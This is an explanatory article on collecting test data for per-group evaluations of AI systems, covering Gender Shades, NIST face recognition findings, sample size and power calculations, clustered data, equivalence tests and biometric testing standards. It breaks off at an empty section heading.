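# Collecting datasets for disaggregated evaluation of AI systems

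## What a per-group evaluation needs from its test data

A disaggregated evaluation reports how well an AI system performs separately for each group of people, for instance by sex, age or skin tone. Similarly, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists several cases where such evaluations exposed problems in AI. For example, five commercial speech recognizers made far more word errors for Black speakers than for white ones, and six systems that identify household objects did worse on photographs from lower-income countries.

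The usual alternative is one score for the whole test set, and a small example from the same paper shows what that score can hide. Take 100 data points, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every A right and every B wrong. Its overall accuracy is each group's accuracy weighted by that group's share of the data:

overall accuracy = (90/100 × 100%) + (10/100 × 0%) = 90%

The system scores 90% overall even though it fails everyone in group B. That score also depends on how many data points the test set's creators included from each group. With 50 from each, the same system would score 50%, and with 99 from group A and 1 from group B, it would score 99%.

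Splitting the score takes a few lines of code. Finding test data that can support the split is much harder.

### The basic terms

A group of interest is one for which the evaluation is meant to report performance separately. An intersectional group, such as women with darker skin, is defined by two or more attributes. A data subject is a person whose image, voice, record or text is in the dataset. One data subject may supply many data points, so twenty photographs of one woman are twenty data points from one data subject. A condition is anything other than group membership that can change performance, such as lighting, camera, pose or background noise.

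Many systems give yes-or-no answers and can therefore be wrong in two ways. In face recognition, a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a match between photographs of two different people. At an office door, a false negative locks out an employee and a false positive lets in a stranger. The two rates have different denominators:

false negative rate = false negatives ÷ all cases where the right answer was "yes"

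false positive rate = false positives ÷ all cases where the right answer was "no"

If a group has 500 data points but 20 are true "yes" cases, its false negative rate is calculated from only those 20.

It is a mistake to report only false positive rates or only false negative rates. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs for the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor below 3. Most earlier reports, they note, had covered only false negatives, and so missed the larger gaps.

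A performance gap is the difference between two groups' values on the same measure. Small gaps can still be serious. If a system has a false negative rate of 1% for one group and 10% for another, the gap is only nine percentage points, but the second group suffers the error ten times as often.

### Exploratory and confirmatory evaluations

An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps without claiming conclusive evidence. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance, such as that the false negative rate is higher for women over 65 than for men over 65, and uses data that can settle it. Barocas and colleagues compare confirmatory evaluations to scientific experiments. As in an experiment, the designers need enough data from every group of interest, in roughly equal amounts, and have to account for every other factor that could affect the result.

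Testing every group under every condition is feasible with two groups and a couple of conditions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six skin types, two sexes and five age bands make 60 intersectional groups. With three lighting levels and two cameras, there are 360 combinations, each of which needs people in the test data.

This is why Barocas and colleagues think most well-known disaggregated evaluations are best understood as exploratory. Outsiders ran many of them, using the data they could get. The newsroom ProPublica, for example, analyzed the risk scores that a commercial system had assigned to criminal defendants. Such records have the strength of reflecting how people encountered the system in practice. But other factors may be correlated with group membership in the records, so a gap between groups may have a cause that the analyst never sees. An exploratory finding can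 still justify action, and it can help researchers decide what to examine in a confirmatory study.

### Four requirements, and what goes wrong without them

According to *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022), the dataset needs enough data points from each group of interest, labels for group membership, realistic variation within each group, and labels for other factors that might affect performance, such as lighting. A dataset that meets three of these requirements can still give misleading results if it fails the fourth.

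#### Enough people in each group

When a group has too few test examples, chance can create or hide a gap in performance between groups. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting*, Paxton, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) tested three skin lesion classifiers and broke down the results by six categories of skin tone. The darkest category had four test images, of which the three models classified one, two and one correctly (25%, 50% and 25%). The next-darkest category had 12 images, and the models scored between 92% and 100% on it.

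It is unsafe to conclude from these figures either that the models are excellent on dark skin or that they are hopeless on slightly darker skin. A classifier with 90% accuracy will get 12 out of 12 right more than a quarter of the time, so even the models with perfect scores could have a problem.

The same table shows how much a conclusion can depend on a few images. Paxton and colleagues retrained the models with a standard correction for underrepresented skin tones, and one model's accuracy, averaged over the six categories, rose from 79.0% to 87.5%. In the darkest category, that model went from one correct image to three, and those two additional images account for 8.3 of the 8.5 points.

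#### Realistic variation inside each group

Test data needs to cover the variation within each group. If the people sampled from a group are too alike, the evaluation measures performance for only part of the group, but readers take the result as applying to all of it. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) gives the example of race labels. People who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin types, so a good score on a benchmark of lighter-skinned Black people would be weak evidence that a system works well for darker-skinned Black people.

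Large groups have this problem too. The lightest skin-tone category in the lesion study had 1,585 test images, more than enough for a stable average. But Paxton and colleagues estimated that accuracy within the category fell by roughly 10% to 20%, depending on the model, from the common skin tones to the rare ones at the far end. The category average could not have revealed this. The exact size of the drop is somewhat uncertain because the dataset's makers had digitally adjusted the images' brightness and hue.

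#### Group labels

Without group labels, an evaluation can report only an overall score, which is then taken to apply to everyone. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that was long the standard test for face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% White. Buolamwini and Gebru point to a system that scored 97.35% on it, but the result was not broken down by race or gender, so nobody can tell from it how well the system recognized Black women.

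If group labels are too coarse, an evaluation can wrongly find no difference between groups. A 2012 study by Farinella and Dugelay, cited by Buolamwini and Gebru, sorted faces into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian" and concluded that ethnicity has no effect on gender classification. The second category includes most of the world's people, so its average error rate can hide a high error rate for one group within it.

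Group labels are often the hardest thing to get. Madaio and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten product teams at three technology companies, and participants described privacy rules that kept them from getting the demographic data they needed. Some teams were considering asking their own colleagues to volunteer it. That would supply labels, but the data would be less varied. One team pointed out that its data would probably all be in English, and a technology company's employees don't represent the full range of its users.

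#### Condition labels

If nobody recorded how the photos were taken, an evaluator can mistake the effects of photography for a difference between groups. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of the institute's face recognition tests, poor photography alone can produce a gap in false negatives. Underexposure can increase false negatives for dark-skinned people, and overexposure can do so for fair-skinned people. A camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people can also increase their false negatives, because it captures their faces at an angle.

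Grother and colleagues found that different groups had higher false negative rates in different datasets. On good-quality U.S. police mugshots, the rates were higher for Asian and American Indian people, and lowest for white and African American people. On poorer photographs from border crossings, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The researchers relate this difference to image quality. An evaluator with only one of these datasets, and no record of how the photographs were taken, could have misidentified the group the technology serves worst.

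Missing labels for test conditions, such as lighting, can also hide a performance gap between groups. Barocas and colleagues note that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, so a test run only in good light will miss the difference. Designers can mirror the conditions of real use, hold conditions constant or vary them across all groups, but nobody can check the result unless the dataset records the conditions.

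### Gender Shades and the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

The best-known disaggregated evaluation in AI began with a shortage of data. Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, wanted to test commercial gender classifiers, which guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. They examined two existing face datasets. IJB-A was a U.S. government benchmark whose makers had set out to make it geographically diverse, and Adience was a benchmark for gender and age classification. Women with darker skin made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A and 7.4% of those in Adience. (Barocas and colleagues print these two figures the wrong way round.)

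The percentages understate the difference between the two datasets. IJB-A had 500 people, so its 4.4% was 22 women. Adience's 7.4% was about 160 women, which is enough for some purposes, although its photographs varied freely in pose, lighting and expression.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), by scraping official portraits from parliamentary websites. Scraping is one of four ways to obtain test data; the others are reusing a dataset, collecting data from a system's own use and recording people directly. The researchers chose six countries whose parliaments had a high share of women: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin. A dermatologist assigned each of the 1,270 people in the dataset a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin, and the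 researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

They then ran three classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the portraits. The table gives each group's share of PPB and the error rates.

| Group | Share of PPB | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, darker skin | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Men, darker skin | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
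| Women, lighter skin | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Men, lighter skin | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The Face++ column is the best argument for intersectional groups. Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, and nearly all of its errors on darker faces were on women. The error rates by skin type alone, 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, hide this difference and wrongly suggest that it did badly on darker-skinned people in general.

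PPB had enough people in each group. The smallest group, women with darker skin, had about 270, and the gaps of 20 to 34 points between that group and lighter-skinned men are far too large to be due to chance. PPB also had group labels, and the skin type labels relied on specialist judgment. The gender labels were weaker because the researchers inferred them from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories to match the classifiers.

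Lighting and pose were roughly constant in PPB, but the dataset had no labels for either, and photos differed between countries. Portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, the Swedish ones had a shadow on the face, and European images tended to have higher resolution. Since about 97% of the darker-skinned people in PPB were members of African parliaments, skin type was correlated with style of photography.

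To check whether differences between the countries' photographs explained the result, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and both skin groups were present. Error rates for darker-skinned women were again the highest, at 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. None of the three classifiers made an error on lighter-skinned women, though there were only about 27 of them, too few to establish a zero error rate. The gap is wide enough to remain even if the true rate is somewhat above zero, so that explanation is hard to support.

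Gender Shades leaves open other explanations for the gap in error rates because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, it did not account for age, facial expression, facial hair, hairstyle, glasses or image resolution. For example, a classifier that relied on long hair as a sign of a woman would make more mistakes in any group where more women wore their hair short, and PPB had no hairstyle labels to test for this. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or norms of gender presentation that were rare in the companies' training data. The study is exploratory because it provides strong evidence of a gap in these portraits but only weak evidence about the cause.

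Gender Shades did not test face recognition, although people have often cited it as if it had, and Grother and colleagues complain about this. Its dataset, PPB, has only one portrait per person, so it cannot be used to measure a false negative rate for recognition, which requires pairs of photographs of the same face.

The companies reacted. According to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, IBM no longer makes facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would stop classifying gender from faces. The League no longer distributes the benchmark's portraits because European data protection law now covers many of them. It has released the classifiers' original outputs instead.

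## How many people each group needs

The smaller the gap an evaluation has to find, the more people each group needs. About 270 women with darker skin were enough for Gender Shades because the gaps in accuracy reached 20 percentage points or more. If a system is 90% accurate for one group of 270 people, an evaluation will reliably detect a gap with a second group of 270 only if that group's accuracy is about 82% or lower. Calculating the number of people needed starts with the uncertainty in a single group's accuracy.

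### The precision of one group's figure

Accuracy on a sample differs by chance from the accuracy a system would have on everyone in the group. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a proportion p measured on n independent people:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. If the method works as intended, 95 of every 100 such intervals contain the true value.

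If a system is 90% accurate on 100 people from a group, the standard error is 3 points and the 95% confidence interval is ±5.9 points. With 1,000 people, the interval is ±1.9 points. Testing ten times as many people makes the interval only about three times narrower because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The width doesn't depend on the group's share of the population, so a small minority needs as many people in the test data as a large majority.

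This interval is unreliable for small groups. In the skin lesion study described earlier, some models classified all 12 images in the second-darkest category correctly. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 12 images are too few to rule out errors on other images in that category.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals fail. They simulated thousands of small test sets for language models, with true accuracies they had chosen themselves, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. With 100 data points, the usual "95%" interval did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate toward 50% and never leaves the range from 0 to 100%. With z = 1.96:

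center = ( p + z²/2n ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

half-width = z ÷ ( 1 + z²/n ) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

The Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100% for 12 correct out of 12, and from 5% to 70% for one correct out of four, which was the result of two models in the darkest category. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval guarantees at least 95% coverage and is slightly wider for 12 out of 12, starting at 74%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide for routine use, but both intervals are far better than the standard formula for a group of a few dozen.

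### Detecting a gap between two groups

A gap is less certain than either group's figure, because chance affects both. Its standard error is:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Two groups of 100, both measured at 90%, give an interval of ±8.3 points on the gap between them.

To plan a dataset, the designer first accepts two risks. The significance level is the chance of declaring a gap when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist, usually 80%. These choices correspond to 1.960 and 0.842 standard errors, and the number of people follows:

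n per group = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If one group's rate is 90% and the other's is 85%, the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so each group needs about 683 people. The table gives the number needed for other gaps.

| Accuracy in the two groups | Gap | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | about 59 |
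| 90% and 80% | 10 points | about 196 |
| 90% and 85% | 5 points | about 683 |
| 90% and 88% | 2 points | about 3,840 |
| 90% and 89% | 1 point | about 14,750 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly three and a half to four times as many people. A study with 80% power still misses a real gap of the size it was designed to detect one time in five. Raising the power to 90% increases the number of people needed in each group from 683 to about 914.

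The level of accuracy matters too. A five-point gap between 99% and 94% needs only about 208 people per group, because results vary less when errors are rare. And Microsoft's error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men in Gender Shades were so far apart that about 30 people per group would have revealed the difference. (The formula relies on a normal approximation, so its smallest answers are rough.)

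Someone judging an existing dataset can run the calculation backward. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that the dataset would reveal with the chosen power:

minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.80 × √( 2p(1 − p) ÷ n )

Here n is the size of each group and p is the average of the two rates. With 100 people per group and a rate of 90% in one group, the result is about 15 points.

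*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias by the sample size a test needs to detect the difference between groups, with a larger required sample indicating a smaller bias. This is a reasonable way to rank gaps by how easy they are to detect, but a poor guide to how much harm they do, which depends on how the errors affect people.

### Only some of the cases count

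The n in these formulas is the measure's denominator, so for a false negative rate it counts only the cases where the correct answer is "yes". Suppose a screening system misses 10% of sick people in one group and 15% in another. Detecting that difference requires 683 sick people from each group, or about 6,830 people per group if 10% of those tested have the disease. Detecting the same difference in false positive rates requires only about 760 people per group, because 90% of those tested are healthy.

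Designers can recruit far fewer people if they deliberately seek out those who have the disease. This does not change the false negative rate, as long as the recruits resemble the people with the disease whom the system will be used on. Recruiting only a hospital's most severe cases would make the rate look too low, because those cases would be easier to detect.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) show how quickly the useful cases run out. They audited a risk model on synthetic patients for 16 disease tasks. For each way of dividing the patients, they calculated a minimum detectable difference from the number of true "yes" cases in the smallest group. They measured each gap as the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates.

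Dividing by race produced five groups, the smallest with about nine "yes" cases. The minimum detectable difference was therefore 60 points, more than twice the average measured gap of 27 points. For age, the minimum detectable difference was 33 points, compared with a measured gap of 11, and the gap was not statistically significant in any of the 16 tasks. Roy and colleagues rightly do not take this as evidence that there is no age gap. For race combined with insurance, the smallest group had about three "yes" cases and the minimum detectable difference was 102 points, larger than any gap could be.

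The minimum detectable difference is a rough guide because it is based only on the smallest group. Differences by neighborhood deprivation were statistically significant in all 16 tasks, although the average gap of 54 points was below the minimum detectable difference of 67. The measure is still a much better warning that a group may be too small than the total number of patients, which was 12,000 per disease in each run.

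Paired tests can also have fewer useful observations than their sample size suggests. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, compares responses to pairs of prompts. Only pairs in which the model refuses one prompt and answers the other help show whether it refuses one side more often. *Qistas* raised the number of pairs in its refusal test from 30 to 50 after a power calculation. Even with 50 pairs, the test can detect a three-to-one imbalance only if the model refuses exactly one prompt in about 30 of them.

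Some measures have no simple formula for sample size, so the designer has to use simulation. The designer generates artificial data with a known gap, runs the planned test, and repeats this many times to see how often the test detects the gap. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) did this for a measure common in education research, the difference between two groups in area under the curve (AUC). AUC measures how well a model ranks students, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 500 students per group, the test reached 80% power only when the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Borchers concludes that studies of the usual size in that field are often too small to support a claim that a model is fair.

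### When no errors occur

A test without errors does not establish an error rate of zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives a simple upper limit:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The perfect scores on lighter-skinned South African women in Gender Shades came from about 27 people, so they are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 11%. Microsoft's perfect score on lighter-skinned men in the full dataset came from about 385 portraits, which limits the rate to about 0.8%.

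The rule matters most for systems that must almost never make a certain error. To show that a face recognition system lets in a stranger at most once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 30,000 error-free comparisons between different people for each group.

Only 100 people are needed to make 4,950 pairs for comparison. But each person appears in 99 of those pairs, so one person whose face resembles many others can cause a cluster of false matches. The 4,950 pairs therefore contain less information than 4,950 independent trials would.

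### Several data points from one person

The same problem arises whenever a dataset has several images or recordings of each person. If a system fails on one photograph of a woman, it is more likely to fail on the next one. The correlation ρ (rho) measures this likeness. It is 0 if two results from the same person are no more alike than results from strangers, and 1 if they are always the same. With m data points per person:

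design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = total data points ÷ design effect

Take 100 people with 10 images each and a ρ of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 images are worth about 270 independent ones. There are two ways to double the collection:

| Collection | Images | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 10 images each | 1,000 | about 270 |
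| 100 people, 20 images each | 2,000 | about 299 |
| 200 people, 10 images each | 2,000 | about 541 |

Doubling the number of people adds 270 to the effective sample size, compared with 29 for doubling the images per person. However many images these 100 people supply, the effective size can't exceed 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333, so they can't provide the 683 independent results needed for a five-point gap. That would take about 253 people with 10 images each.

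Designers rarely know ρ in advance. A pilot study or an earlier dataset can supply an estimate, and it is wise to plan for a somewhat higher value, because photographs from a single session tend to be very alike. Once the results are in, the analyst can use a clustered standard error, which estimates the correlation from the data. In its usual form it adds up the products of every two deviations from the average that belong to the same person:

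clustered standard error = √( ordinary standard error² + sum of those products ÷ N² )

Here N is the total number of data points. Bowyer and colleagues tested this correction on simulated exam questions that shared a reading passage, which poses the same problem, and found that it also gave unreliable intervals when the dataset was small. So a dataset with 2,000 images of 15 people is still small, regardless of how it is analyzed.

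### Dividing a fixed total among groups

Most projects have a budget for a fixed number of people, whom the designer must divide among the groups. Proportional allocation gives each group its share of the population, and a simple random sample does roughly the same without planning. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example from kidney medicine. A random sample of 511 patients, the minimum for building the model according to a standard planning tool, would contain about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. At that rate, an evaluator who wanted 683 Asian patients would have to sample almost 27,000 people.

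Equal allocation includes the same number of people from each group. Suppose that 90% of a system's users belong to group A, where its accuracy is 95%, and 10% belong to group B, where its accuracy is 80%. If the budget covers 1,000 people, equal allocation includes 500 from each group.

| Allocation | Group B's accuracy | Gap between groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (900 and 100) | ±7.8 points | ±8.0 points | ±1.5 points |
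| Equal (500 and 500) | ±3.5 points | ±4.0 points | ±1.8 points |

Sampling the two groups equally halves the uncertainty in the gap and makes the overall figure only slightly less precise. Collecting more data from group A alone would barely reduce that uncertainty. With 10,000 people from A and still 100 from B, the interval on the gap would be ±7.9 points, almost the same as before.

The overall figure does need a correction. In the equal sample, the system gets 87.5% of cases right, which understates its accuracy for the real mix of users. The evaluator recovers the right figure by weighting each group by its share of the population:

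overall accuracy = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

Equal groups are the better default whenever the purpose of a study is to measure a gap. The optimal split gives more people to the group with more variable results, here about 650 to group B, but it only narrows the interval from ±4.0 to ±3.8 points, and the designer would have to know the accuracies before measuring them. Borchers found that with groups split 90 to 10, power to detect an AUC difference of 0.1 stayed low even with 2,000 students in total.

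When there are many groups, a common compromise is to set a minimum number of people for every group and divide the remaining places in proportion to the groups' population sizes. The minimum should be based first on the smallest difference in performance between groups that would matter, and then on the budget.

### Many groups at once

Six skin types, two sexes and two age bands make 24 intersectional groups. If an analyst tests each group against a fixed standard at the 5% significance level, and the system treats all of them equally, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Comparing every group with every other takes 276 tests and produces about 14 false alarms on average.

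The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It protects well against false alarms but requires a larger sample. With 24 tests, detecting a five-point gap takes about 1,340 people per group instead of 683. Roy and colleagues used a milder alternative in their audit, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings.

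A designer can also run fewer formal tests. *Qistas* formally tests only a few hypotheses that pool all the prompt pairs of one type. For single subject areas, which have 30 to 40 pairs each, it reports intervals without a test. This fits the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory evaluation. The dataset has to be large enough for the groups named in the hypotheses, and for the remaining groups the designer describes the results and their uncertainty.

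Chance also distorts the gap between the best and worst groups, which is the most popular summary of a per-group table. If the 24 groups each have 50 people and a true accuracy of exactly 90%, the best and worst scores will be about 16 points apart on average. A reader who sees 98% for one group and 82% for another would probably suspect discrimination, even though the true accuracy is the same for both.

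Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of the differences between groups exaggerate those differences, by proof for some summaries and by simulation for the others. The error is largest when groups are small. It also distorts comparisons between attributes. For example, a system can look more unequal by language than by age only because the data has 40 languages and 15 age bands.

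For one summary, the variance of the group scores, they give an exact expression for the excess:

expected variance of the scores = true variance between groups + average squared standard error

The correction subtracts the last term. In a simulation of 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%, the corrected estimates centered on the true value of zero, and the uncorrected ones did not.

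Calculating a confidence interval for this estimate is harder. Analysts often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples from the data and recalculates the estimate each time, but this resampling adds more noise. In the simulation with equal groups, the bootstrap's 95% intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 repetitions, even with the first correction. When Lum and colleagues also subtracted the noise added by resampling, the intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

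Correcting the intervals can change a conclusion. In one experiment, a model was trained to predict income from U.S. census records, and the test data was divided by race and age. The smallest age group held 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates, but the corrected intervals included zero difference.

An evaluator who wants to report the worst-performing group can check whether its low score was due to chance by collecting fresh data for that group and measuring it again. If the low score was mostly chance, the new score will be closer to the average.

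### Showing that a gap is absent

Companies that want to report that their system works equally well for everyone cannot rely on a test that finds no significant gap, because a small dataset can produce the same result even when a gap exists. For example, the *Eigen-guided transformer* paper, which describes a model that forecasts kidney disease, compares prediction errors across age, sex and ethnic groups. It finds that the highest group error is 1.32 times the lowest and presents this as a sign of equitable accuracy. The model may well be equitable, but the lowest error comes from only ten Asian patients, too few for the ratio to establish this.

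According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the usual test flags gaps too small to matter when the dataset is very large and misses real gaps when it is small. The paper recommends an equivalence test instead. The evaluator sets a margin in advance, which is the largest acceptable gap, and the system passes only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. At the 5% level, the 90% interval for the gap must lie entirely inside the margin.

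For two groups with the same true accuracy p, 80% power requires:

n per group = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

At 90% accuracy and a margin of ±5 points, each group needs about 617 people. A margin of ±2 points raises this to about 3,850. A true gap between groups that is smaller than the margin also raises the requirement, even though the system should still pass. With a true gap of two points (90% against 88%) and a margin of ±5 points, each group needs about 1,340 people.

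Two companies have recently published tests of this kind on their own products. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) examined software that recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or pass the case to a human. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and set a margin of ±5 points. The intervals for sex, age and a rough proxy for income were well within that margin.

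Race was recorded in only 920 cases. Error rates for white and non-white patients differed by 0.6 points, with an interval from −4.8 to +3.7, which is just inside the margin. Selvaraj and colleagues still call the result inconclusive, because the comparison had only a 51% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and because the interval crossed the margin once they adjusted for the type of treatment and other characteristics. The adjusted intervals justify their caution, but the low power is a weak reason, since an interval inside the margin rules out a larger gap whatever the sample size.

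Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, tested Resemble AI's detector of cloned voices on 10,240 audio clips. Three of the four authors work for the company. The team counted two groups as equivalent if a stricter 99% interval on the accuracy gap fell within a margin of ±2 points. Accuracy was 97.9% for male speakers and 98.7% for female speakers, with an interval on the gap from −1.4 to −0.1 points. The interval excludes zero, so the difference between the sexes is statistically significant, but it is also inside the margin, so the groups count as equivalent.

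One weakness of the study is its margin of two percentage points, which is large for a detector that is wrong on only 1.7% of clips. Müller and colleagues defend the margin by comparing it with drug trials that allowed 3.5 to 12 points. But a system with error rates of 1.3% for one group and 3% for another could pass. Even at the measured rates of 2.1% and 1.3%, the detector makes about 1.6 times as many errors on male voices.

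The calculation also treats all clips as independent, although speakers contributed several recordings and the cloned clips imitate the same speakers. A design effect of about 3.3 would widen the gender interval past the margin. If each speaker supplied 50 clips, a ρ of 0.05 would produce a design effect that large. A design effect of about 2 would be enough to widen the interval past the margin for the comparison between eastern and western states.

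Müller and colleagues also split sets of 2,560 similar clips into random halves, between which no real difference could exist, and repeated the equivalence test. It failed on two of the four splits. A failed equivalence test on a small dataset is therefore not evidence of a gap, and the evaluator can only report that the question is open.

### Groups too small for a significant result

Some groups are so small that only a very large difference in error rates would be statistically significant. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of people overall, and the test data has ten people from one group. Even if the system's true error rate for that group were also 10%, it would make three or more errors among the ten about 7% of the time. The result would be hard to explain by chance only if the system made at least four errors, a rate of 40%.

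*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the resolution limit and calculates it for a range of group sizes. For decisions such as loan approvals, the paper compares each group's rate of unfavorable decisions with everyone else's. If 30% of people overall get an unfavorable decision, at least six people in a group of ten must get one for the result to be significant. If the overall rate is 50%, at least nine must. If it is 90%, the group needs at least 35 people, all with unfavorable decisions, because 35 in a row have a 2.5% chance of occurring without any discrimination.

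Their method chooses between two tests based on the amount of data. It counts the favorable and unfavorable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation. This starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the data, and draws many plausible values of the gap. The method reports a violation if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero.

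Ferrara and colleagues compared the size-adaptive test with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 points, using two standard datasets, one on criminal defendants and one on income. They repeated each analysis on 20 random divisions of the data. For one small group of defendants, the fixed rule reported a violation in about half of the divisions, while the size-adaptive test found no significant violation in any of them. In a large group from the income data, the size-adaptive test detected a gap that the fixed rule did not flag.

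Consistency is an improvement, but for a tiny group the result is nearly always "no violation detected", whether or not the system is fair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which builds on the method, places the resolution limit at the point where statistical uncertainty exceeds the gap.

The same paper proposes a score that counts only the part of each group's gap that chance cannot explain. If the interval for a group's gap includes zero, that group adds nothing to the score. This suits the paper's main purpose of stopping developers from retraining models to fix gaps that are only noise. The score would be risky as a published measure of fairness, because wider intervals can only lower it, so a company could improve its result by testing fewer people. Evaluators who use it should list the groups without a confirmed gap as unresolved and give the number of people in each.

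*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the dilemma behind these methods. As groups are defined more finely, the performance figures for each group lose their meaning, and measures that combine them become nonsensical. Measures that relax the standard for small groups make estimation possible but are morally inadequate, because those groups may most need protection. The direct solution is to collect more data. Where that isn't possible, statistical methods that borrow information from related groups can help, but they require further assumptions.

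### Rules such as "100 per group"

Many teams would prefer a fixed minimum, and 100 people per group is a natural choice. The table shows what a team can conclude from a sample of that size when the system is about 90% accurate.

| Task | Result with 100 people in each group |
|---|---|
| Measure one group's accuracy | ±5.9 points |
| Detect a gap with 80% power | Only gaps of about 15 points or more |
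| Detect a five-point gap | Succeeds about 19% of the time |
| Measure a false negative rate when 10% are true "yes" cases, with one miss in ten | Anywhere from 2% to 40% |
| Show that the gap is within ±5 points | Fails even if both groups score 90%, because the interval is ±7 points |

One hundred people per group is enough to find a severe failure in an exploratory evaluation. It is too few to detect a small gap, to assess most false negative rates or to support any claim of equality at this level of accuracy. These figures assume one data point per person and correct group labels, and wrong labels would raise the number needed.

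The fixed numbers in published work are mostly lower, and they serve other purposes. Ferrara and colleagues' method uses 30 only to choose which calculation to apply. *Qistas* marks any result from fewer than 25 pairs as "insufficient sample" and reports only an interval. Its software applies the rule automatically, so nobody can drop it when the results are inconvenient. This is a sensible use of a fixed minimum because it prevents an overconfident claim without implying that 26 pairs would be enough.

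Merging small groups is harder to justify. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, a study of a cancer model, combined every race category with fewer than 20 patients into "Others". In one of its two datasets, this left only White, Others and patients with no recorded race. The combined group's average is more stable, but like any coarse label, it can hide differences between the groups it covers.

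ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), part 10 of the 19795 series, is the international standard for demographic testing of biometric systems, such as face and fingerprint recognition. It requires testers to justify their sample size and to write a test plan before they begin. The plan must state the groups, the performance measures, the size of the difference that the test should detect, the target sample size, and the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference. These are the inputs to the power formula above. The standard also has a clause on sample size requirements and an annex with an example estimate.

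The ISO/IEC standard does not define an acceptable gap. ISO/IEC leaves that decision to regulators and the organizations that buy the systems. The standard may change before long, since ISO/IEC decided in early 2025 to revise it.

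## Covering the variation inside each group

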